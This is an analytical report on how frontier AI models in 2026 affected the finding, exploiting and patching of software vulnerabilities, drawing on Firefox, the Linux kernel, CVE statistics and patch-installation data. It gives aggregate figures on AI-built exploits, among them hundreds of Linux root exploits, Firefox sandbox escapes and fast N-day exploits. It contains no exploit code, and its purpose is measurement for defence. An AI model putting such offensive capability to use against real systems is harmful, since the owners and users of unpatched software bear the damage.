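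*Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports about 30,000 CVEs from all sources over the same four months. The 33 organizations say they verified more than four times as many flaws. Part of the difference comes from delay, because finders customarily wait up to 90 days before publishing, which is why Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator". Many other flaws may never receive a CVE, especially those a company fixes on its own servers without customers having to do anything. Cloudflare said it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but in Mosk's data it has no CVEs in April or May and about one a month from June to September.

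Epoch AI (2026) counted published high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large vendors and open-source projects. The monthly record before Mythos was about 490, and the count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Across all sources, the monthly number of such CVEs rose from about 1,700 in October 2025 to about 8,500 in October 2026.

The security company Empirical Security is more sceptical in *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, written while the US government had suspended access to a later Mythos model. It examined the 100 organizations that issue the most CVEs and found a recent, statistically measurable acceleration at only 24. It also criticized others for adding up a hand-picked group of issuers, a complaint that fits Epoch's list of 21. But a steep rise at a quarter of the issuers is compatible with Epoch's totals, and would mean that the search for flaws has sped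 up a great deal at some issuers and hardly at all at others.

Repairs lag far behind discoveries in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic explained that most 90-day disclosure windows were still open, that its count missed unannounced fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

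The first explanation has weakened with time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public records in November, which showed 37,966 findings, 7,349 listed individually and 217 fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws, compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic (2026) defines its "candidates" as everything the model proposes before anyone has checked it. The fixed share of the 7,349 listed flaws is about 3%, which is still tiny even if Anthropic has missed many quiet fixes.

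### From more disclosures to harder targets

The evidence indicates that large vendors find and publish far more flaws than before. Judging whether their products have become harder to attack also requires knowing how many exploitable flaws remain.

Suppose a browser contains 1,000 such flaws, all equally easy to find, and the vendor removes 200. An attacker's expected time to find one is then inversely proportional to the number left, so it rises by a factor of

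1,000 / (1,000 − 200) = 1.25

If the browser started with only 300 flaws, removing the same 200 would make the search three times as long. Both vendors would publish 200 CVEs, so Mosk could not distinguish them from his data. Vendors also ship new code every month, which brings new flaws that he has no measure of either.

Real flaws vary in how easy they are to find, which could help defenders. Attackers with a model similar to the vendor's will tend to find the same easy flaws first, so removing those may slow attackers down more than calculated. But this advantage lasts only while attackers' models are no better than the vendor's.

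Maintainers of curl, a program for moving data over the internet, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview searched its code. The search turned up one low-severity flaw and four false alarms (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In contrast, Google's disclosures had averaged about 670 a month from June to September, yet Google later assigned 62 CVEs to Chrome flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found, including 13 ways out of the browser's sandbox (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*). These results suggest that months of intense searching can uncover nearly all the flaws that models of a given strength can find in a small, much-audited program, while a very large one still has serious flaws for the next model to find.

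Epoch AI points out that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws in an equally well-funded search. If so, the reference point depends on continued spending as much as on the best available model. A vendor that stops searching when the credits run out could accumulate undiscovered flaws again as it adds new code.

The results also may not hold for other vendors, because Anthropic chose firms whose software others depend on, and those firms have large security teams that can check reports and ship fixes. Even for the Glasswing firms, Mosk observes when a vendor released a fix but not whether any user installed it.

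### What a threshold keeper can track

Public records are good enough to show a change in vendors' behaviour, and a keeper needs no privileged access to follow them. The keeper should use the same list of vendors at each review, because reporting habits differ widely. Linux, for example, began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and was soon assigning them to thousands of routine bug fixes. The keeper should also save a dated copy of the data, because figures for past months can change. Epoch's revision of severity scores raised the pre-Mythos record from about 440 to about 490. The keeper should report exploited flaws as a number as well as a share.

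| Indicator | Public source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| High- and critical-severity CVEs a month, for a fixed list of vendors | CVE List, Epoch AI's data | How many serious flaws vendors publish | How many remain, or flaws repaired without a CVE |
| Flaws credited to the vendor's own team | Vendor advisories, CVE credits | Whether vendors are finding more themselves | Who found the 27% of flaws in Mosk's data with no named finder |
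| Days from reserving an identifier to publication | CVE List | Whether a rise comes from old reports or recent ones | When the vendor first found the flaw |
| Days from an outside report to a fix | Zero Day Initiative advisories | Whether repairs keep pace for one steady stream of reports | Reports still waiting, and flaws the vendor found itself |
| Number of flaws exploited before or soon after disclosure | Catalogues kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and by VulnCheck | Large changes in attacks on these products | Small changes, and attacks nobody noticed |
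| Serious flaws a new model finds in code already searched, with the cost of the search | Reports by developers and maintainers | Whether the remaining flaws are becoming scarce for that model | Anything about searches whose results or budgets stay private |

The last indicator comes closest to measuring how hard a product is to attack. If a stronger model finds fewer serious flaws in the same product than its predecessor did on the same search budget, the vendor has probably made the product more secure. A fall in CVEs is much less informative when the search budget is unknown, because the vendor may have searched less.

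The overlap between searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same code independently. The first finds 100 flaws and the second finds 80, including 40 that the first team also found. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 200. Together the teams have found 140 different flaws, leaving about 60. The estimate is usually too low, because two models trained in similar ways tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

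Anthropic already records duplicates, but its records aren't yet consistent enough to measure this. They showed 2 duplicates in September, according to VulnCheck, and about 1,654 in November. A jump that large in two months more likely reflects a change in how Anthropic records duplicates than a sudden shortage of flaws.

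## Checking whether software hardened with one model withstands the next

Suppose a vendor searches its code with the best available model, fixes what turns up, and repeats until it finds nothing serious. The code may have few flaws left or many that this model can't find, and nobody can tell which until someone searches again with a stronger model. If many remain, the code will stop being hard to attack once attackers get the stronger model.

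### The argument that flaws run out

Long before AI, security specialists argued about whether serious software flaws are sparse or dense. If a program has ten, each fix removes a tenth of an attacker's opportunities, and a persistent vendor can fix them all. In a program with ten thousand, an attacker who loses one flaw can use another.

A 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gives a reason to expect persistence to pay off for defenders. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), further investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both have invested little, and the defender when both have invested a lot. Any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so two sides that search hard enough end up finding the same ones.

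A small calculation shows the pattern. Say a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. The defender fixes everything it finds, which leaves the attacker with

usable flaws = N × q × (1 − q)

If software has 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones when each side finds 10% of them, and 25 when each side finds half. The number falls back to 9 when each side finds 90%, and to about 1 at 99%.

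In April 2026, Mozilla released fixes for 271 Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that remains true of stronger models, there may be no new class of flaws for them to find.

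### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that both sides search equally well. Suppose the attacker gets a new model that finds 90 of the 100 flaws, while the defender has searched only with an older model that finds 50. The attacker then has 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 usable flaws, five times as many as when both sides find 90.

It also assumes that the program stays the same. A vendor that fixes all 100 flaws and then ships 5 new ones a month has 30 after half a year, unless it searches new code as carefully as the old. The defender also has to do the searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests a little gains an advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

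A vendor may also miss some kinds of flaw no matter how often it repeats a search. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break unwritten rules about how a program should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A vendor that relies on crashes to confirm its findings can therefore stop finding new crashes well before it has found all the flaws.

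*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether and how AI shifts the balance is more useful than asking which side it favours. For someone maintaining a threshold, this means measuring how many vulnerabilities a new model finds in software that defenders have already searched with the previous one.

### Firefox after several models

Firefox is a good test because Mozilla has searched it repeatedly for security flaws and published how many it fixed. Mozilla's first experiments, with models such as GPT-4, produced too many false alarms to be useful. In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla a batch of real flaws. Mozilla fixed them and built its own search system, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 and later Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month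 in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

The April total includes the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It attributes the rise to both the stronger model and better tools for directing it. Its engineers were pleased with the progress but wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's flaws.

In November, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 further high-severity flaws in Firefox. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, as saying that the flaws turned up even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the browser. His comment endorses a product launch, but Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many flaws it had missed.

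A stronger model therefore found fewer than half as many high-severity flaws as Mythos Preview. The easier flaws may be running out, or OpenAI may have searched less. The two counts come from different teams using different tools, and neither was reported with a search budget. The figure of 81 also doesn't show how many of the flaws were in code that Mozilla had added since April.

Mozilla bases its high rating on the kind of crash a flaw produces and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past the browser's layers of protection, so the count also doesn't measure how many ways there are to break in.

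Better models also make known flaws more dangerous. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than earlier reports had suggested, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Anthropic saw a larger effect in the spring, when it gave two models the same set of flaws in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 built working exploits twice, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A vendor that postpones a fix because nobody can exploit the flaw can't count on that remaining true when a better model is released.

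Some of Mozilla's earlier work held up better. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with objects that its privileged code relied on. Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. It later found in its logs that the models had tried many times to escape this way and had failed every time. A change like this blocks a whole class of attack, including versions nobody has found yet, so it is more likely than a list of individual fixes to withstand a stronger model. It can still fail if a later model finds a way around the lock.

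### The Linux kernel in July and October

OpenAI ran the same testing system on Linux twice, three months apart, with a different model each time. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the second run, in mid-October 2026, which used the model OpenAI released in November as GPT-6 Cyber. The target was the latest kernel on machines running an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, 2026).

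The search covered about 7% of the kernel's code, the security-relevant parts that an ordinary user can reach. Within 12 hours, the agents had listed 2,308 possible flaws. They reproduced 1,724 of them and built exploits for the 948 mentioned earlier, 588 of which were new. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need an account on it.

The table compares this run with the July run and with a smaller test on a hardened kernel. The July figures come from ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. The smaller test used an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a programme that rewards researchers for exploits against a kernel with fewer exposed features. Cost per exploit is the total cost divided by the number of exploits.

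| Run | Model | Target | API cost | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Linux kernel | $513,690 | 166 | About $3,090 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, before release | Latest kernel, ordinary desktop Linux | $1,213,430 | 948 | About $1,280 |
| Hardened-kernel test | Same system as in October | Adapted kernelCTF | $32,936 | 21 | About $1,570 |

Exploiting a flaw cost less than half as much in October as in July. If the flaws were running out, the cost should have risen. At July's price, the October budget would have bought about 390 exploits instead of 948. The earlier model exploited only 166 flaws in July, so at least 782 of those exploited in October were ones it had missed or failed to exploit, or that developers had added since.

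It is harder to say how much of this gain came from better searching. The totals count exploited flaws, so a model that is better only at building exploits raises them without finding anything new. Specialized training may also account for part of the gain, because GPT-6 Cyber is a specialized model and GPT-5.6 Sol is a general one. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialized model of the earlier generation, had flagged more than 400 flaws of this type in a popular kernel that OpenAI did not name. Flagging a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so that figure can't go in the table, but it suggests the gap between generations is smaller than the difference between 166 and 948.

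An error in an early run gives another hint about how dense the flaws are. Human reviewers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed exploits had gained control through an unknown flaw, not the one OpenAI had assigned. The same few flaws may account for several of the 20, but such flaws are probably not rare in this code if agents stumbled on them in a tenth of their successes.

The hardened kernel yielded far fewer exploits, but each cost only about a fifth more. An attacker needs just one, so the hardening added little to the cost of a first break-in. It matters more to the defender, who can realistically fix 21 flaws in a few weeks. OpenAI's system produced its 21 exploits in 112 hours. Google's programme had accepted 26 exploits for unknown flaws of this type in 2026, though Google has not confirmed that OpenAI's would qualify.

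Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this kind, or 16 to 55 times what the October run spent per exploit. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a hardened target is one whose exploits are rare and expensive. By that standard, an ordinary Linux desktop was no longer hardened in October against an attacker who had this model and an account on the machine. OpenAI similarly advises treating any ordinary account on a machine without the latest patches as equivalent to full control if the attacker has enough resources.

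### Old flaws and repeated finds

The age of the flaws found can show which stock of flaws a search is drawing on. Two of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla described had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. Anthropic said that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were 10 or 20 years old, and that the oldest, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27. These flaws had gone undetected through years of human review and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail.

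Old flaws support both sides of the argument. They show that a new method can reach a layer that earlier ones missed, but their number is limited because new code doesn't add to it. If the flaws found in one product become younger with each new model, the old ones are probably running out and most of those left come from recent changes. Isolated examples can't show such a trend, so whoever maintains the threshold would need the age of every flaw found in each search. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as it enters the code, which would keep new flaws out if the checks are good enough.

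Another sign is how often separate searchers find the same flaws. By the time OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and manual analysis, maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 Linux flaws, 43 more had fixes in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. OpenAI did not count 360 of the flaws as new, which is the sum of the 61 and the 299, so it probably treated a flaw as known if others had fixed or raised it by then. If so, about 38% of the flaws had more than one finder within a short time, as one would expect if many people were using similar models to search a limited set. The true rate is lower if OpenAI's own reports started some of the discussions.

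ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as remarking in early November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". If so, the queue of known flaws was shrinking, but that is weak evidence about the undiscovered ones.

A comparison of three models gave a very different result. The security firm Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, audit the same three open-source packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that only one of the 121 potential issues came from all three models. Another 20 came from two models, and each of the other 100 came from only one model.

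These were mostly unconfirmed issues, and false alarms are less likely to overlap than real flaws. Each model also ran only once. A model can give different results each time it runs on the same code, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Echo could have measured this by running each model twice. Still, the automated tests that Echo ran on the more serious findings support the same conclusion. Mythos 5.1 had the most findings that passed, with 25 against 9 for GLM-5.3 and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for six of the seven passes on one package. A defender who uses only the strongest model overall may therefore miss flaws that an attacker finds with a weaker one.

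### Adding the model to the date

The evidence partly supports both positions. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a model of a given strength can find only some of them. Repeated searching appears to leave fewer of those flaws to find, most clearly in small, heavily audited programs such as curl. But in the autumn of 2026, new models still found hundreds of serious flaws in Firefox and the Linux kernel combined, after months of searching with earlier models.

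A claim that software is "hardened" should therefore state the date and the strongest model that defenders had already used to search it. A browser described as "fully patched on 1 March 2027" may have last been seriously searched with a model two generations old. A fuller record would also list any other models used, the budget, and the parts of the code they covered. For the October Linux run, it would list GPT-6 Cyber, $1.2 million and 7% of the kernel. It would also note that many fixes were still pending, because finding a flaw doesn't make software more secure until someone fixes it.

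The same record helps to separate a stronger model from new code, which neither the Firefox counts nor the Linux ones do. Suppose a vendor has searched a program with Model A and fixed what it found. A tester then runs three searches with equal budgets:

1. Model A on the repaired version finds 10 more flaws, so the first search was nearly complete for that model.
2. Model B, which is stronger, finds 60 flaws in the same version. About 50 of them come from the change of model.
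3. Model B finds 75 in a version that differs only by six months of new code, so the new code probably added about 15.

If the second number stays close to the first as new models appear, the flaws are running out. Each search needs several runs, because chance could otherwise produce differences as large as these.

The timing of a test can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold, as in the earlier example of a browser whose vendor searched it for vulnerabilities over the summer. Testing the model before that search shows how dangerous it would be to release it immediately, while testing it afterwards shows how dangerous it would be to release it after giving the vendor a head start.

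Most pre-release tests will happen before defenders have searched their software with the new model, so each big improvement will tend to cross a threshold based on targets hardened with the previous generation. If the developer is about to sell the model to everyone, that crossing is a real warning, because the targets will be that exposed on the day of release. The developer can fairly use the later verdict only for software that the vendor has searched with the new model and repaired.

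OpenAI expects the gap between models to matter less over time. It thinks that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever flaws a given project has, and that weaker models may be able to build exploits once those flaws are public. If the forecast is right, people who maintain thresholds will eventually learn little from the model's name, and the date of the last installed patch will matter most.

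## Following fixes into installed systems and live defence

If the date of the last installed patch will eventually matter most, anyone judging a threshold needs to know how far the systems in use lag behind the newest version. After a flaw is found, people have to check that it is real and how much damage it could do (validation), repair it, and release the fix before it can be installed.

AI has greatly sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities. It also helps validate and repair them, but not enough to keep pace with the new findings. According to Mosk's figures, the largest vendors release fixes about as quickly as before, and there is little sign so far that AI has shortened the time it takes to install them.

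### Checking and repairing what models find

After a vendor confirms that a reported flaw exists in its product, every organization that runs the product has to decide whether the flaw matters on its own network. In a column for SC Media, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security-testing company BreachLock, says an organization must find out whether it runs the affected version, whether an attacker could reach it, what other protections stand in the way, and which team is responsible for the machine. The whole industry can use a single discovery, but each organization has to answer these questions for itself. Sehgal argues that AI has made discovery cheaper but has not made validation faster.

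His company sells validation, and he is too pessimistic about the vendor's part of it. A model can often confirm a flaw by triggering it, as OpenAI's agents did in the October Linux run. Bug-bounty platforms, which pass researchers' reports to companies that pay for valid ones, also use AI to screen reports. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency firms, said in October that AI handled 70% of its reports with no human involved (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). The figure doesn't measure how many real flaws the AI rejected by mistake.

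Sehgal's argument fits the customers' part better. ProjectDiscovery (2026), which makes scanning tools, surveyed 200 security practitioners, and two thirds said they spent more than half their time checking findings by hand. In a later ProjectDiscovery survey, described in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026), nearly half of the teams at organizations with 5,000 or more employees closed findings or moved them down the list when they had no time to verify them fully. Among the teams that did this, 57% said that at least three quarters of the findings they did check were real. The skipped findings may be weaker than the checked ones, but many are probably real too. Just over a third of respondents said AI helped them sort findings faster, while nearly half said it was adding to their backlog.

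Repairs can get faster while the number of unrepaired flaws grows. Sprague (2026), chief executive of HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, reported in *AI floods security teams with findings* that the company's customers were fixing critical flaws about 50% faster, but their backlog of unresolved critical flaws had grown nearly 29-fold.

Both can be true because an average repair time counts only repaired flaws. Suppose a company receives 10 reports a month and fixes 9 of them, taking 30 days each. Reports then rise to 20 a month, and the company fixes the 9 simplest in 15 days each. Its average repair time has halved, but its backlog now grows by 11 a month instead of 1. The 29-fold rise would also be much less alarming if the backlog grew from 10 flaws to 290 than if it grew from 1,000 to 29,000.

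HackerOne is a vendor describing its own customers, and its publications disagree about the details. *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, by two of its executives, Aggarwal and Singh, reports that in the year to March 2026 the average time to fix critical flaws fell by 73% and the critical backlog rose 25-fold. It also reports that submissions grew by about 76% while the number of flaws fixed each month fell by about 46%. HackerOne's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* gives the same 76% growth in submissions but a 19% rise in repairs. The company's annual report, HackerOne (2026), puts the growth of the whole backlog at 131%, whereas Aggarwal and Singh found a 21-fold rise. These figures may cover different periods or customers. They consistently show that individual repairs have become quicker and that the backlog has grown, but they don't establish by how much.

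According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs forced curl's bug-bounty programme and one run by HackerOne to close.

### How long installation takes

The best evidence on how often organizations install fixes comes from flaws that attackers are already using, because organizations have most reason to fix those. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that the more than 13,000 organizations it covered fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024.

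Part of the data comes from Qualys, which sells software for managing security flaws and supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more of the Qualys results. *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a different group, customers of the security-testing company Synack. The table compares the three sources.

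| Whose data | What they timed | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Median time for an organization to fix a listed flaw fully | 43 days | 32 days |
| Qualys | Share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 35% | 27% |
| Qualys | Median time from detecting a flaw to closing the case | 9 days | About the same |
| Synack | Average time for a customer to fix a flaw | 38 days | 63 days |

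The 9 days and the 43 days can both be right. Qualys counts cases, and a case appears to be one flaw on one machine, while Verizon measures the time until the organization has finished patching. A company with 100 vulnerable laptops might patch 60 of them within 9 days and the last one on day 43. An attacker who needs only one way in can use the last laptop, so the longer figure matters more for judging hardness.

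Synack's improvement is harder to compare with the others. Its testers most often report flaws in web applications, which customers often run themselves. Repairing a flaw and installing the fix are then nearly the same job, because the customer doesn't have to wait for a vendor or update a fleet of laptops. Synack's customers have also chosen to pay for continuous testing.

Abbasi attributes the slowdown in his data to the volume of cases. Cases linked to CISA's catalogue rose from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025, and organizations closed more of them than in any earlier year. They patched 63.7 million cases before CISA had listed the flaw, which was 30% more than the year before but a smaller share of the total. About 9% of all cases, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of a fix. Abbasi concludes that machines must take over the work, which is what Qualys sells, but his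 figures don't depend on that conclusion.

None of these figures measure the effect of the 2026 models. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, a period that ended six months before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners. The figures are a useful baseline for the next edition because they show how quickly organizations installed fixes before the surge in disclosures.

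### How a released fix can help an attacker

Attackers can locate the flaw that a fix repairs by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Suppose the new version adds a line that rejects file names longer than 255 characters. The old version evidently accepted longer ones, so an attacker can start by sending it a very long name. Without the fix, the same attacker would have had to search the whole program. Although the fix makes the program harder to break into for those who install it, it makes every unpatched copy easier to break into.

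In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much models speed up building exploits for known flaws, or "N-days". They gave several models 18 recent Firefox security patches. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of them, and the best of the other models managed 2. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, the first exploit was ready within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox came out. Firefox is open source, so a change to its code can be visible before ordinary users can install it.

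Windows is a harder case because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model had to work from the compiled program. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview worked from the fixes for 21 Windows kernel flaws and managed to crash the system using 18 of those flaws. For 8 flaws it built exploits that gave an attacker greater control of the machine, all within 18 hours. Anthropic says Windows fixes typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organization's machines, with forced restarts on day 11.

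A longer patch gap therefore isn't needed to make unpatched systems more exposed. If release is day 0, then

exposed time = day of installation − day the first exploit works

Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. An organization that installed a fix on day 43 was exposed for 13 days if the exploit took 30 days to build. If a model builds the exploit in one day, the same organization is exposed for 42 days. To get back to 13 days, it would have to install the fix by day 14, about three times as fast.

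This calculation applies to an attacker who is ready to use the exploit at once. Anthropic notes that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time. The study measured only exploit development, though Anthropic thinks this had been the slowest part because experts were scarce.

Incident records show that attackers were getting faster long before these models. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers were using the flaw before the fix was released. Some articles, including the one on the ProjectDiscovery survey, omit the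 minus sign and so wrongly place the first attack a week after the fix.

The average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers did exploit, and it's sensitive to a few cases in which attackers had been using a flaw for months. Other series use different definitions and give very different values. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cites a median of 771 days in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025, based on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. The 2018 values differ by a factor of 12, so a threshold keeper should follow a single series. Both series fell steeply before any model could write exploits reliably, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of the year, likewise concludes that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

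Prompt patching still helps when the average is negative, because more attackers arrive once a fix is out. Mandiant found at least two groups exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the fix, and three more afterwards. A customer who patched on the first day would have been too late for the first two groups but in time for most of the others.

Data from after April 2026 don't yet show the wave of attacks that faster exploit-building might cause. The security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity CVEs in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws held at about 40. This agrees with Mosk's finding that attackers were not detectably using the additional flaws. The headline of Rapid7's press release (Rapid7, 2026) gives a jump "from 8% to 40%" for exploited flaws, which is hard to reconcile with about 40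 exploited flaws in a quarter with thousands of serious disclosures. The count is safer to use until Rapid7 explains the percentage.

### A three-day deadline

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws much sooner and let them postpone the rest. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) describes four risk factors:

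- the affected system is connected to the internet
- the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- attackers can automate the exploit
- a successful attack gives partial or total control.

A flaw with at least three of these factors has a three-day deadline, whereas federal deadlines have historically averaged two to three weeks. CISA analysed one agency's flaws and found that 1% would get the three-day deadline, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

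Agencies have 180 days to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, gave its suppliers until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can currently meet a three-day deadline.

The 1% is likely to rise, because one of the factors, whether exploitation can be automated, depends on what attackers' tools can do. If a flaw takes a specialist weeks to exploit by hand this year but a model can exploit it unaided next year, it gains a risk factor even though the software and the directive haven't changed. An agency that can meet the deadline for 1% of its flaws may not be able to meet it for 5%.

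### Finding and removing intruders

ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes CISA's warning that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor" who got in earlier. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that, in the most severe cases, CISA's directive also requires agencies to check whether someone had already broken in.

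Large organizations leave this work to a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for intruders and responds to them. AI can most plainly help by sorting alerts. Suppose a network produces 1,000 alerts a day, 5 of them from real intrusions, and the staff can examine 100. If they choose at random, they will find one real alert every two days on average. If a model ranks the alerts and puts 4 of the 5 real ones in the top 100, the same staff will find 4 a day. The fifth is less likely to be examined than if the staff chose at random. Attackers will try to make their activity resemble the real alerts that the model ranks low, and the groups Mandiant investigated already imitate administrators and limit themselves to tools they find on the victim's network.

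Hunting means searching for intruders who haven't set off an alert. A model can read far more records than a person can, but only if the records exist. Mandiant found attackers who had put hidden software on network equipment and kept their access for nearly 400 days. Many organizations delete logs after 90 days, and such equipment often can't run detection software, so a model may have no record of how the intruder got in.

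Defenders also have to respond in time. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another stealing data or locking up files. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than 8 hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A person who reads the alert an hour later may still be in time, since in one case 70 minutes passed before the second group began working by hand. Software that isolates machines automatically would act sooner, but a false alarm could lead it to cut off a hospital server.

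Mandiant's figures on detection are mixed. Organizations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of its 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024, and took about nine days. When an outsider told them, it took a median of 25 days, up from 11. Across all cases, the median time an intruder went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant doesn't separate organizations that use AI from those that don't. It also mostly sees intrusions serious enough for someone to call in investigators, so one that a good security team stopped in ten minutes is unlikely to appear in its figures.

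To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could plant intrusions in a working network, assign some shifts at random to use the AI tool, and record how long each intruder stayed in the network and what it reached. Alerts closed per hour would be a poor measure because a tool can raise that number by dismissing alerts about real intrusions.

### Agents attacking and defending the same machines

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacker started with only the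 opponent's network address.

With two teams in each match, there were 46 results for each role:

| What counted as success | Share of teams | Teams (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% | 13 |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% | 25 |
| Defender also kept every service fully available | 23.9% | 11 |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 15.2% | 7 |

The 54.3% is the share of teams that patched at least one flaw, not the share of flaws patched. It is significantly higher than the attackers' 28.3% (p = 0.0193), so a gap this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal. But a defender can patch one flaw and still be compromised through another. Under the two stricter criteria, the defenders' rate falls below the attackers', and the difference is no longer significant. With so few matches, the lack of significance doesn't show that the sides were equal.

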